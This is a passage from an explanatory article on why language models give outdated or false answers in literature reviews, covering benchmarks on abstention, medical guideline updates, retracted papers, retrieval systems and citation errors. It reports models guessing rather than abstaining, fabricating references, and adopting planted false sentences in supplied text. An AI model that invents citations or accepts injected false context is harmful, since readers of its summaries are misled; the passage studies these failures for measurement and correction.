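Other sentences in the survey would go out of date at the same time. The problem was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). A statement that six were unsolved became false on September 8, and the number dropped to four when the Riemann hypothesis was settled on November 20. OpenAI's agents also answered a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, so a survey of fluid dynamics would contain at least two errors.

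A later cutoff will not immediately fix this. Training data that ends in October 2026 would contain decades of text calling the Navier–Stokes problem unsolved and only a few weeks calling it solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prizes, requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny before it considers an award, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. Official pages that treat a problem as open until the prize is awarded could still list this one as open until late 2028 or beyond.

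A cutoff can also fall between a claim and its correction. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, with full solutions to 63 per cent and special cases of another 27 per cent. By October 10, it had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). A model whose training data stopped on October 7 could learn the original claims without the corrections. The same can happen with any paper retracted after the cutoff.

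### When models guess and when they abstain

Since a model can answer fluently without the relevant knowledge, developers have to train it to write "I don't know", and some succeed far better than others. LLMLagBench gave every model the same instruction not to speculate. After its last break, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 per cent of questions, while Gemma 3 4B declined 13 per cent and got nearly all the rest wrong. In a literature review, such a guess might be an invented result or a citation to a paper that does not exist.

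Scoring methods can encourage models to guess. LLMLagBench gives zero for both a refusal and a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by trying. Pęzik and colleagues compared Mistral Small 3.2 with PLLuM 24B, a version of it with continued pretraining. On events from 2025, the original model declined nearly every question and got all 15 of its attempts wrong. Of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, PLLuM earned full marks on 20 and scored zero on 81 per cent. PLLuM scores higher on average, although most readers would prefer the model that declined to answer when it lacked the information.

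Charging for mistakes changes the calculation. If a right answer is worth one point, a wrong one costs c points, and a guess has probability p of being right, the expected gain from guessing is:

gain = p − c × (1 − p)

If the chance of a correct guess, p, is 8 per cent, close to PLLuM's rate of full marks, guessing raises the expected score only when the penalty for a mistake, c, is below 0.09 points. In a medical review, a false result can do far more harm than a missing one, so c should be well above one. The model should then answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

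Even a model that abstains well can give outdated answers. Many LLMLagBench questions contain a date, which makes it easy for a model to recognise that an event is too recent. A request such as "What is the recommended treatment for this condition?" contains no date. Training the model to admit ignorance does not help much here, because it has an answer that was correct when its training data ended.

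Llama 3.1 70B declined 86 per cent of the news questions about events after its last break, in September 2023. But when Pęzik and colleagues asked whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action, it answered without expressing doubt. It relied on older, less protective American thresholds and did not mention that 15 had become the European Union's limit in February 2024.

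## When new evidence contradicts what the model learned

Adding the European limit to the prompt would probably have corrected Llama's answer about blood lead, but the older American thresholds would still be in its weights, and a summary could still repeat them even when the prompt contains a current document. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict between supplied text and learned knowledge from contradictions between documents in the prompt, and from inconsistencies within a model's learned knowledge, which make it answer differently when a user rewords the question.

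### What a failed update looks like

Patients with rectal cancer often receive radiotherapy or chemotherapy before surgery. If doctors then find no sign of the tumour (a "complete clinical response"), they can monitor the patient closely and operate only if the cancer returns. In 2021, the Spanish Society of Medical Oncology and two partner groups reserved this "watch and wait" strategy for clinical trials and individually selected patients. In their 2025 guideline, they tell doctors to present it as an option to anyone with a well-documented complete response, because cancer outcomes are comparable to those after surgery. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) include this revision among their examples in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*.

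Suppose a user pastes in the 2025 text and asks for the current position. These invented answers illustrate three ways a model could go wrong:

| Answer | Error |
|---|---|
| "Doctors should reserve watch and wait for clinical trials and selected patients." | Ignores the new text |
| "Doctors should offer watch and wait as an option, but only within clinical trials." | Mixes old and new |
| "Watch and wait is now an option for patients treated for rectal cancer." | Reports the change but drops its main condition |

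The answer that omits the condition is the hardest to catch because nothing in it is outdated. But without the condition, the option appears to apply to patients who still have a tumour, whom the recommendation does not cover.

### ChronoEvo

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make such errors. They used GPT-5 to find direct revisions in 3,411 guideline histories assembled by Guan and colleagues, extract the changed recommendations and check each one in a separate pass. The resulting benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 revisions of 12 kinds: additions (541), changes to diagnosis (177), procedures (164), doses or schedules (152), strength or certainty (149), thresholds (116), wider patient groups (104), monitoring (76), removals (75), replacements (73), narrower patient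 groups (65) and other changes (17).

The researchers tested their main model, Qwen3-4B, under three conditions. In the full-evidence condition, the prompt gave the clinical topic, the old recommendation and its year, and the relevant text from the new guideline and its year. It also included an instruction to update the recommendation. The prior-only condition left out the new evidence, and the closed-book condition gave only the topic. They also tested another 13 models in the full-evidence condition.

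GPT-5 then graded the full-evidence answers. An answer "recognised" the revision if it reflected the direction or meaning of the change, and "fully incorporated" it if it included every clinically important part. GPT-5 judged separately whether the answer was clinically correct. The table shows eight of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
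| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models, did not fully incorporate 22 per cent of the revisions. The prompts were short, so the context window's size limit cannot explain this. Newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, may do better, but ChronoEvo's results do not cover them or any Claude or Gemini models.

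Qwen3-4B had particular difficulty with replacements, in which new guidance takes the place of old guidance on the same question. It recognised 94.5 per cent of them but fully incorporated only 41.1 per cent (30 of 73), compared with 72.0 per cent of removals. The difference between replacements and removals remained statistically significant after Zeng and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, but the overall variation among the 12 kinds of change could be due to chance.

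Two surgeons independently assessed 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades, then settled their disagreements. They found that 92.3 per cent of the answers recognised the revision and 52.0 per cent fully incorporated it. GPT-5 had judged that 57.3 per cent of the same answers fully incorporated it, so the automatic grades may be slightly too high. The surgeons judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically incorrect. The other 83 left something out or changed a detail but were still consistent with the new guidance.

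Telling Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority had little effect. The share of clinically correct answers rose from 80.2 to 82.6 per cent, and the share that kept outdated guidance fell from 5.9 to 4.3 per cent. The share that fully incorporated the new evidence rose from 58.5 to 59.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Zeng and colleagues do not report these grades for the prior-only and closed-book answers. They did compare the full-evidence answers with the old recommendations, and 90.2 per cent of the answers shared more wording with the new recommendation than the old recommendation did. Qwen3-4B therefore usually drew on the evidence, but this comparison does not show how much worse its answers would have been without it.

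### How much of this is old knowledge?

Qwen3-4B did not fully incorporate 41.5 per cent of revisions, but only 5.9 per cent of its answers kept outdated guidance, and 4.5 per cent combined incompatible old and new elements. Together, these two errors account for at most about a quarter of the failures.

The 5.9 per cent figure slightly understates persistence, because nearly a third of the revisions were additions, which usually leave little old guidance to keep. Without additions, the figure is about 7 per cent. The rate was highest, at 10.7 per cent, when a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, for example from "may be considered" to "should be offered".

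Many of the remaining errors were omissions, some minor and others serious enough to change who should receive a treatment. Qwen3-4B was less likely to fully incorporate longer recommendations, which have more conditions to omit. The prompt also asked for a concise answer, which may have encouraged the model to drop details that the grader looked for. Models also omit details when nothing contradicts their training, as when Llama 3.3 left the doses and duration out of its summary of the dulaglutide trial. Much of the gap between recognition and full incorporation may therefore be ordinary summarising error.

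Even when an answer kept old guidance, the model may have taken it from the prompt, which included the old recommendation, rather than from training. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Context Changes* that outdated information in the prompt can cause errors by itself. They repeatedly assigned new values to a variable and asked for the latest one, so the training data could not supply the answer. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 331 gave an earlier value of the same variable.

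The current value was still present in the model's computation. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read it from Qwen's internal state, and on wrong answers of this kind the classifier gave that value an average probability of 84.8 per cent. They trace the error to attention. If one current statement and four old ones receive the same attention score, the old ones together get 80 per cent of the attention that the five share. A folder of papers can easily contain one new trial and four older ones that reported the opposite.

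Qwen also returned old values more often when Guo and colleagues moved a mention of an old value closer to the question. The rate rose from 14.8 to 36.7 per cent, even though the text labelled the mention as historical. GPT-4o made no such errors in either arrangement. However, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered only 9 of 40 questions about logs in which 2,048 operations moved items between 16 slots, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when they received only the final state. Few literature reviews require so many dependent steps, so the log results are more useful as a warning about long chains of updates than as an estimate of errors in summaries.

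A fairer test of learned knowledge gives the model the new guidance without the old. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested seven Gemini models this way, the newest being Gemini 3.8 Flash. They wrote 630 patient cases around changes to *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors, between December 2025 and September 2026. On average, 70.9 per cent of the models' answers followed the new guidance when the prompt contained only the case. Adding the updated article raised this to 85.9 per cent.

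The remaining 14 per cent of answers cannot have copied an old recommendation from the prompt, but they do not necessarily reflect old knowledge, because a full article covers many kinds of patient and the model has to find the advice for the one in the case. On a broader set of 3,200 cases, every model did better with only the relevant section than with the whole article, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 96.2 per cent. A user who knows which section has changed may therefore get a more accurate answer by supplying only that section. These percentages come from a Gemini grader, which Bergamaschi and colleagues had calibrated against doctors' ratings on a different set of cases.

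### Guideline histories and the limits of search

Guan and colleagues tested whether models know which recommendation belongs to which year. Their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions that each name a guideline and its year. The options are the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible alternatives and "I don't know". Without any documents, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71 per cent of the time, the outdated one 15 per cent and the two alternatives combined only 3 per cent, so its mistakes were mostly old guidance rather than random guesses. Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines instead of dropping at the training cutoff, as the idea of an effective cutoff would predict.

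A summary also has to apply old definitions to old studies. In 2022, the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity defined adult obesity as a body mass index of 25 or more. Its 2024 guideline also requires another measurement, such as waist circumference. Under that guideline, a woman with an index of 24.2, a large waist and diabetes can count as obese. A model that applied the 2024 definition to a trial from 2022 would misdescribe the participants.

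Models do badly at identifying which recommendation applied in a given year. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in each question so that the older recommendation became correct, accuracy fell to between a quarter and just over half of its previous level, depending on the model. In another test, they asked whether a model agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 3.6 per cent of cases. Its answers usually fluctuated from year to year with no clear pattern.

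Guan and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search access through ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical tools, and Biomni, a biomedical research agent. Scores without search were higher in this test than in the first, which also included versions of each question with the options rearranged or relabelled.

| Model and question | No search | ToolUniverse | Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, current guidance | 78.1% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
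| GPT-4.1, older guidance | 27.4% | 30.9% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5, current guidance | 79.7% | 85.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5, older guidance | 37.7% | 51.9% | 43.6% |

Changes of about one percentage point on 721 questions mean little. The clearest gain came when GPT-5 used ToolUniverse, which improved its score on questions about older guidance by 14 points, but it still got nearly half of them wrong.

In one case, the model incorrectly answered a question about follow-up after treatment for a gastrointestinal tumour. It had found the right guideline but also retrieved other documents, and Guan and colleagues blame conflicts among them for the error. However, the search record shows that the model fetched the guideline's abstract, which contains no follow-up schedule, so it may instead have lacked the detail it needed.

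### When the supplied text is wrong

Language models can update their knowledge because they readily accept new text, but this also means a bad document can replace correct knowledge. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 per cent.

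The models adopted the false answer less often when they had already answered the question themselves. Even then, when told that a new source disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted it 85.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0 per cent. The models were also somewhat less likely to abandon well-known facts. In this version of the test, Llama 4 Maverick gave up 84.6 per cent of its answers about obscure subjects but 53.8 per cent of those about popular ones. Most research findings are written about far less than a famous film, so they probably get little of this protection.

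Earlier studies seemed to disagree about how often models keep a learned answer when a passage contradicts it. In 2021, researchers swapped a name in an otherwise unchanged passage, and models kept their learned answer about 47 per cent of the time. In a 2024 study, models read fluent passages written to support a false answer and accepted it about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, since a passage with one altered name still contains clues to the original. A weak paper is usually fluent and internally consistent, so it is more like the passages in the 2024 study.

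Whether a model should follow the supplied text depends on the task. A summary of one paper should report what the paper found, even if the finding is wrong, while an account of the whole field should weigh that paper against the other evidence. Instructions can change how much a model relies on the text. When Jeripity Venkata told models to use their own knowledge, they followed a false sentence in the document in 6 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with nearly all cases when told to rely only on the document. Users can check how a paper affects an answer by asking the same question with and without it and investigating any difference.

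When Bergamaschi and colleagues supplied the outdated version of an article, all seven Gemini models followed the new guidance less often than with no article. Even relevant documents can harm a small model's other answers. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, found that retrieved text raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on cancer staging by two points but lowered its score on a general clinical benchmark from 0.247 to 0.177.

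### Retracted papers

When a paper has been retracted, the model's learned knowledge may be more reliable than the supplied text. Journals retract papers because of serious errors or misconduct, but copies without a retraction notice still circulate. A model that has learned of the retraction should therefore mention it even when the supplied copy has no notice.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted well before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS-120B labelled 82 per cent of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84 per cent and DeepSeek R1 70B 88 per cent. The models' answers often cited the lack of a retraction notice in the supplied text, which suggests that the models relied on that text and not on their training. When they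 did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

About one in a thousand answers for papers that had not been retracted wrongly said they had been. A claim that a paper is retracted is therefore worth checking, but a denial provides almost no evidence that it isn't. If 1 per cent of the papers in a collection are retracted and the model identifies 18 per cent of those, 0.8 per cent of the papers it labels as not retracted are actually retracted.

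Models are even less likely to mention a retraction when nobody asks about it. In 2025, Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT evaluate each of 217 papers 30 times, all of which journals had retracted or critics had questioned. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or criticisms, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites another 2025 study, in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers.

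Tools built for research do not reliably handle retracted papers. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, relevant articles, a summary, its retraction status and the reason for the retraction. ChatGPT 5 performed best, handling all five requests correctly for eight papers. The three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not handle all five correctly for any paper.

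The topic overviews are the closest of these tasks to a literature review. SciSpace included the retracted paper without a warning in 8 of 15 cases, ScienceOS and Consensus in 6 each, ChatGPT 5 in 3 and Microsoft Copilot in 2. A tool with a low count does not necessarily recognise retractions, because it also avoids this error when it fails to find the paper.

*Dead Science Walking* proposes scoring AI research systems on this problem:

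score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) ÷ (all citations that support a claim)

A review with 50 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted trial, would score 0.98 even if its main conclusion depended on that trial.

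## Retrieving papers at the time of the question

Research tools such as SciSpace and Consensus find papers for users, who would otherwise have to find them and paste them into a prompt. When a user asks a question, the tool searches a large collection and places the most relevant text in the model's context window. The model can then cite work published after its training cutoff and draw on a collection far larger than any context window.

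OpenScholar is a useful example because its developers, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released its code, models and index. Asai, He and colleagues first described it in *OpenScholar* (2024). *Nature* accepted the work for publication in February 2026, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

### From question to cited answer

OpenScholar prepares its collection in advance. It splits the text of 45 million open-access papers into 250-word blocks, so a 6,000-word paper becomes 24 blocks. It then adds the paper's title to each block, which produces about 234 million passages in total.

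A small language model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Training moves the embeddings of related texts closer together, so a passage about raised transaminases can end up near a question about liver damage even though the two share no words. Systems of this kind usually measure closeness by multiplying two embeddings number by number and adding up the products:

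closeness = Σᵢ qᵢ × pᵢ

Here qᵢ and pᵢ are the i-th numbers in the embeddings of the question and the passage.

One of the test questions asks how physicists can cool levitated nanoparticles, which are tiny particles that float in a trap, often one made of laser light. ("Cooling" means slowing the movement of the particle as a whole.) OpenScholar would handle it in six steps:

1. The software computes the question's embedding and finds the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to it.
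2. A language model turns the question into keywords, perhaps "levitated nanoparticle cooling". Semantic Scholar returns abstracts of the ten most-cited papers for each keyword. A web search of academic sites adds up to ten more results, in full where the text is free and as abstracts where it isn't.
3. Another small model, called a reranker, scores how relevant each candidate passage is to the question. The software keeps the best ten, with no more than three from any one paper.
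4. The main language model drafts an answer from those ten passages and cites them by number.
5. The same model writes up to three comments on its draft. If a comment points out missing material, such as cooling inside an optical cavity, the model also writes a new search query. It then revises the answer for each comment in turn, using any new passages.
6. The model looks for claims that need a citation but lack one, and adds a citation to a supporting passage.

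The first search is fast because the passage embeddings already exist, but the small model had to compress each passage without access to the question. A reranker processes the question and the passage together, so it can better distinguish a paper that explains how to cool nanoparticles from one that mentions cooling in passing. But it has to run once for every passage, which is practical for a few hundred candidates but not for 234 million.

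With GPT-4o as the main model, OpenScholar's answer described cavity cooling, two kinds of feedback cooling and a related method called cold damping. A physicist who answered the same question covered similar material in less detail. OpenScholar's answer scored 5 out of 5 for coverage and 4 for relevance, while the physicist's scored 4 for coverage and 5 for relevance.

### How good are the answers?

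To test the system, Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench, a set of 2,967 expert-written questions in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Most of the questions have no reference answer, so they can test only the citations. For 100 computer science questions, experts listed the points that a good answer should contain. For the remaining 108 questions, which span several fields, they wrote full answers, spending an average of 56 minutes on each.

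The table shows results on the 100 computer science questions. The citation score is an F1 score that combines the share of claims with a supporting citation and the share of citations that support their claims.

| System | Correctness | Citation score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 | $0.01 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | $0.05 |
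| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 | $0.003 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | $0.30–2.30 |

Giving GPT-4o retrieved passages raised its correctness score by 7.4 points, and OpenScholar's other steps added 5.3. These gains partly reflect how correctness is scored. Expert-listed points account for 60 per cent of the score and general qualities, including length and citations, for the rest, so a model with no usable sources scores lower even if its facts are right.

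Asai and colleagues made OpenScholar-8B by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 130,000 examples, many of them generated by running the pipeline with a larger model. It beat GPT-4o by 6.1 points and PaperQA2 by 5.5, at half the cost of GPT-4o. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release about the published study, reports the same margins.

Sixteen experts then compared the systems' answers with the 108 expert-written ones. They preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o 70 per cent of the time, OpenScholar-8B 51 per cent and GPT-4o alone 32 per cent. OpenScholar's main advantage was coverage. Its answers were also at least twice as long, which could have swayed the experts, so Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of them to roughly the length of a human answer. The experts still preferred the short versions or called a tie in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for the full-length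 answers.

These preferences are weaker evidence about accuracy, because the experts spent about five minutes on each comparison and did not grade the citations. An automatic checker assessed the citations separately. On these questions, it found supporting citations for 43 per cent of OpenScholar-8B's claims and 42 per cent of the experts', so OpenScholar's citations are about as accurate as an expert's by this measure. The measure is strict, since a sentence gets no credit for a citation in the sentence next to it.

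### Which steps matter

Asai and colleagues removed one step at a time and repeated the computer science test. Each cell gives the correctness score followed by the citation score.

| Step removed | OpenScholar with GPT-4o | OpenScholar-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 / 39.5 | 51.3 / 47.9 |
| Reranking | 52.4 / 22.9 | 49.6 / 28.2 |
| Self-criticism | 55.1 / 31.0 | 51.1 / 50.2 |
| Citation check | 55.6 / 30.6 | 49.3 / 44.0 |
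| Fine-tuning | – | 49.4 / 42.3 |

Reranking mattered most, especially for citations. Without it, the main model receives and cites more passages that are on topic but do not answer the question.

Self-criticism helped GPT-4o but did almost nothing for the small model, whose citation score was slightly higher without it. With only 100 questions, differences of a point or two could be chance. Revision can also make an answer worse. When Asai and colleagues generated training examples with Llama 3.1 70B, the judge model rated the first draft above the final version about 20 per cent of the time, because later rounds had over-edited the text or made it repetitive.

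Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate with ten retrieved passages than with five, but its accuracy fell beyond ten, even though 25 passages take up only about 8,000 tokens of its 128,000-token context window. A fine-tuned version of the same model worked well with up to 20 passages, so the limit came from how the model used the text, not from the size of its window.

### Letting the model decide when to search

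PaperQA2, from the research organisation FutureHouse, gives the model more control. *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes four actions the model can take in any order: search for papers by keyword, gather evidence from them, follow citations to related papers, and write an answer. If the first search finds little, the model can try other keywords.

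PaperQA2 ranks passages by embedding and keeps the top 30. A language model then summarises what each passage says about the question and scores its relevance, and only the highest-scoring summaries go into the final prompt. A passage that is mostly about vacuum equipment might shrink to one sentence giving the temperature a nanoparticle reached. The system can therefore consider more text for each question, but every summary costs money and may omit a detail.

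Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings that appear in the body of recent biology papers but not in their abstracts. PaperQA2 answered 66.0 per cent of all questions correctly and declined 21.9 per cent. Of the answers it gave, 85.2 per cent were right. Human biologists answered 67.7 per cent of all questions correctly, but only 73.8 per cent of the answers they gave were right. They had about a week, full access to their institutions' journals and a payment linked to their results. PaperQA2 found about as many correct answers as the biologists did, and made fewer mistakes because it more often declined when it lacked the evidence.

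Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers made the system search, gather evidence and answer in a fixed order. But the most accurate runs averaged only 1.26 searches per question, so being able to search again mattered for a minority of questions. Removing the summaries also reduced accuracy, except with weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote such poor summaries that the system did better without them.

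In another test, PaperQA2 wrote 240 encyclopedia articles about human genes. Experts assessed statements from these and from the matching Wikipedia articles without knowing which were which. They found that the sources supported 86.1 per cent of PaperQA2's cited statements and 71.2 per cent of Wikipedia's.

PaperQA2 scored low on correctness in the OpenScholar comparison partly because its answers were short. They averaged 167 words on the expert-answered questions, compared with 579 for OpenScholar-8B, and short answers cover fewer of the points on an expert's list. Asai and colleagues also could not give PaperQA2 the licensed papers that its developers used.

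### Fabricated citations, with and without search

A model that answers without retrieving papers can cite plausible titles that belong to no real paper. When Asai and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way, 79 per cent of the papers it cited in computer science and 95 per cent of those in biomedicine did not exist. The preprint's abstract gives the range as 78 to 90 per cent. All the papers OpenScholar-8B cited were real, because it can cite only passages that the software has supplied.

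Those figures are for a model from May 2024. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 citations from ten more recent or smaller models, all without retrieval. The share with no close match in three scholarly databases ranged from 11.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini improved on GPT-4o-mini (45.3 per cent), but Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 (48.8 per cent). The true fabrication rates are probably a little lower, because a follow-up check found that eight of 75 supposedly fabricated citations were real.

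Every model in Naser's study did worse when asked for "recent and influential" papers than for "seminal and foundational" ones. Naser reports rates of 74.1 and 55.0 per cent, but these are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of about 42 per cent, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. That direction is consistent with models knowing less about the period just before their training cutoff.

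Larger models also fabricate citations. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and found fabrication rates of 14 to 95 per cent, as reported in Rao and Callison-Burch's *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026). Models may also be citing more often. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that without internet access, the 2026 versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen cite far more than their 2025 versions, so users see more fabricated references per answer even where the share of fabricated references has not risen. One possible explanation is that developers now train models to use search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and that the models keep citing when search is off, with no retrieved papers to base the citations on.

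Search reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave as sources. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 per cent of the addresses did not work. For 3 to 13 per cent, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine also had no record, which suggests that they never existed, although this count would include any real pages the archive had missed. Google's report-writing agent had the highest rate of apparently fabricated addresses, while OpenAI's equivalent had one of the lowest, at 3.5 per cent.

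Language models can make mistakes when citing real papers, even when they can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search switched on, the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for complete reference entries. The models got 83.6 per cent of the individual details right, such as the year or journal, but only 50.9 per cent of entries were entirely correct. Some entries had one wrong number, while in others the authors, title and venue were all wrong, as if the model had substituted another paper.

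A citation can also be accurate but fail to support the sentence it is attached to. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) checked claims from conversations about law, research, medicine and code against the full text of the cited sources where they could. One model cited a real paper about a set of test questions and wrote that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. When Claude Opus 4.5 had no web search, about 60 per cent of its claims failed these checks, compared with about 30 per cent when it did.

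The rates below measure different things, so they show the scale of each problem but not which model is best.

| Source | Search | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asai and colleagues | No | GPT-4o's cited papers that did not exist | 79–95% |
| Naser | No | Citations with no close match in databases | 11–57% |
| Rao and colleagues | Yes | Web addresses that probably never existed | 3–13% |
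| Rao and Callison-Burch | Yes | Reference entries with at least one error | 49% |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | Opus 4.5's claims with a missing or unsupportive source | about 30% |

Software can correct the simpler errors. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing web addresses, the share of dead links fell from 5–16 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Rao and Callison-Burch used a program to fetch each paper's official record and asked the model to revise its entry to match, which raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent. Neither tool can check whether the paper supports the claim.

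Many researchers evidently skip these checks. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports a rise in non-existent citations in scientific manuscripts, mostly from many papers with a few such citations each. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing tend to have more of these citations (correlation 0.44). A retrieved passage can therefore contain a fabricated citation, which a model may copy into a review.

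### What retrieval leaves out

Retrieval moderately improves results on average. Venkatesh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of medical systems in which it multiplied the odds of success by 1.35. A model that was right 70 per cent of the time without retrieval would be right about 76 per cent of the time with it. Some of the remaining errors occur because models fail to use the evidence they are given, but many arise before any evidence reaches the model.

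The search may miss important papers. Venkatesh and colleagues found that, for biomedical questions requiring a short summary, the top ten results of a standard keyword search contained on average 73% of the relevant material. Embeddings find passages with different wording, but compressing a passage into one list of numbers can obscure important details, such as the "not" in "did not reduce mortality". Text search also misses results that appear only in a figure. When Venkatesh and colleagues added figure captions to the prompt, the answers' word overlap with reference answers rose only from 0.407 to 0.414, but captions often describe a graph without giving its values.

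Self-criticism can recover only some missed papers. A model can retrieve more text only if it detects a gap, and it may not detect that a method invented after its training cutoff is missing.

Even a relevant passage may lack the information needed to interpret it. OpenScholar splits papers into 250-word passages, regardless of where an argument ends. In the trial of dulaglutide for young people with type 2 diabetes, one passage might report that blood sugar fell, while another gives the doses and the participants' ages. If the model receives only the first passage, even a faithful summary will be broader than the trial's findings. Adding the paper's title to every passage helps when the title mentions the patients or the treatment, but few titles list exclusions or side effects.

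For paywalled papers, the system may have only the abstract. An abstract usually gives the main result but leaves out many secondary ones. OpenScholar does not use licensed text, so it may find a trial but have no access to its tables. By design, none of the LitQA2 questions can be answered from an abstract.

Ranking papers by citations helps to filter out obscure or weak work, but it puts new papers at a disadvantage. OpenScholar takes the ten most-cited papers for each keyword from Semantic Scholar, and its final ranking also uses citation counts. In the sample that Rao and Callison-Burch used, the median recent paper in medicine, materials science and quantum computing had no citations, while the median popular one had between 500 and 3,567. A new trial that overturns an accepted treatment starts with no citations, but the trials it contradicts may have hundreds. Some experts who judged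 OpenScholar complained that its suggested papers were outdated or less relevant than more representative work. Asai and colleagues suggest using publication dates in the ranking.

An index also has a cutoff. The main datastore in OpenScholar's evaluation contained papers only up to January 2023, although the experts prepared their questions and answers in mid-2024. GPT-4o's declared training cutoff was October 2023, so its training data extended nine months past the main collection it was searching. Semantic Scholar and web results could fill some of the gap, but mostly with abstracts or papers that already had many citations.

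Updating an index is much easier than updating a model. Asai and colleagues later switched to a collection that runs to October 2024, and the same retriever found many papers from 2023 and 2024 without further training. Ai2 has since made a full-text index available through Semantic Scholar.

Web search seems to have a similar delay. With search on, GPT-5 got 59.7 per cent of reference details right for AI papers from 2025 but only 34.6 per cent for those from 2026. Its training cutoff was October 2024, before any of these papers appeared, so learned knowledge cannot account for the difference. Rao and Callison-Burch, who collected the papers in March 2026, attribute it to search engines not yet having indexed the newest ones. A summary from a tool with live search may therefore miss papers from the past few months without any sign that they are missing.

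### Passages or whole papers?

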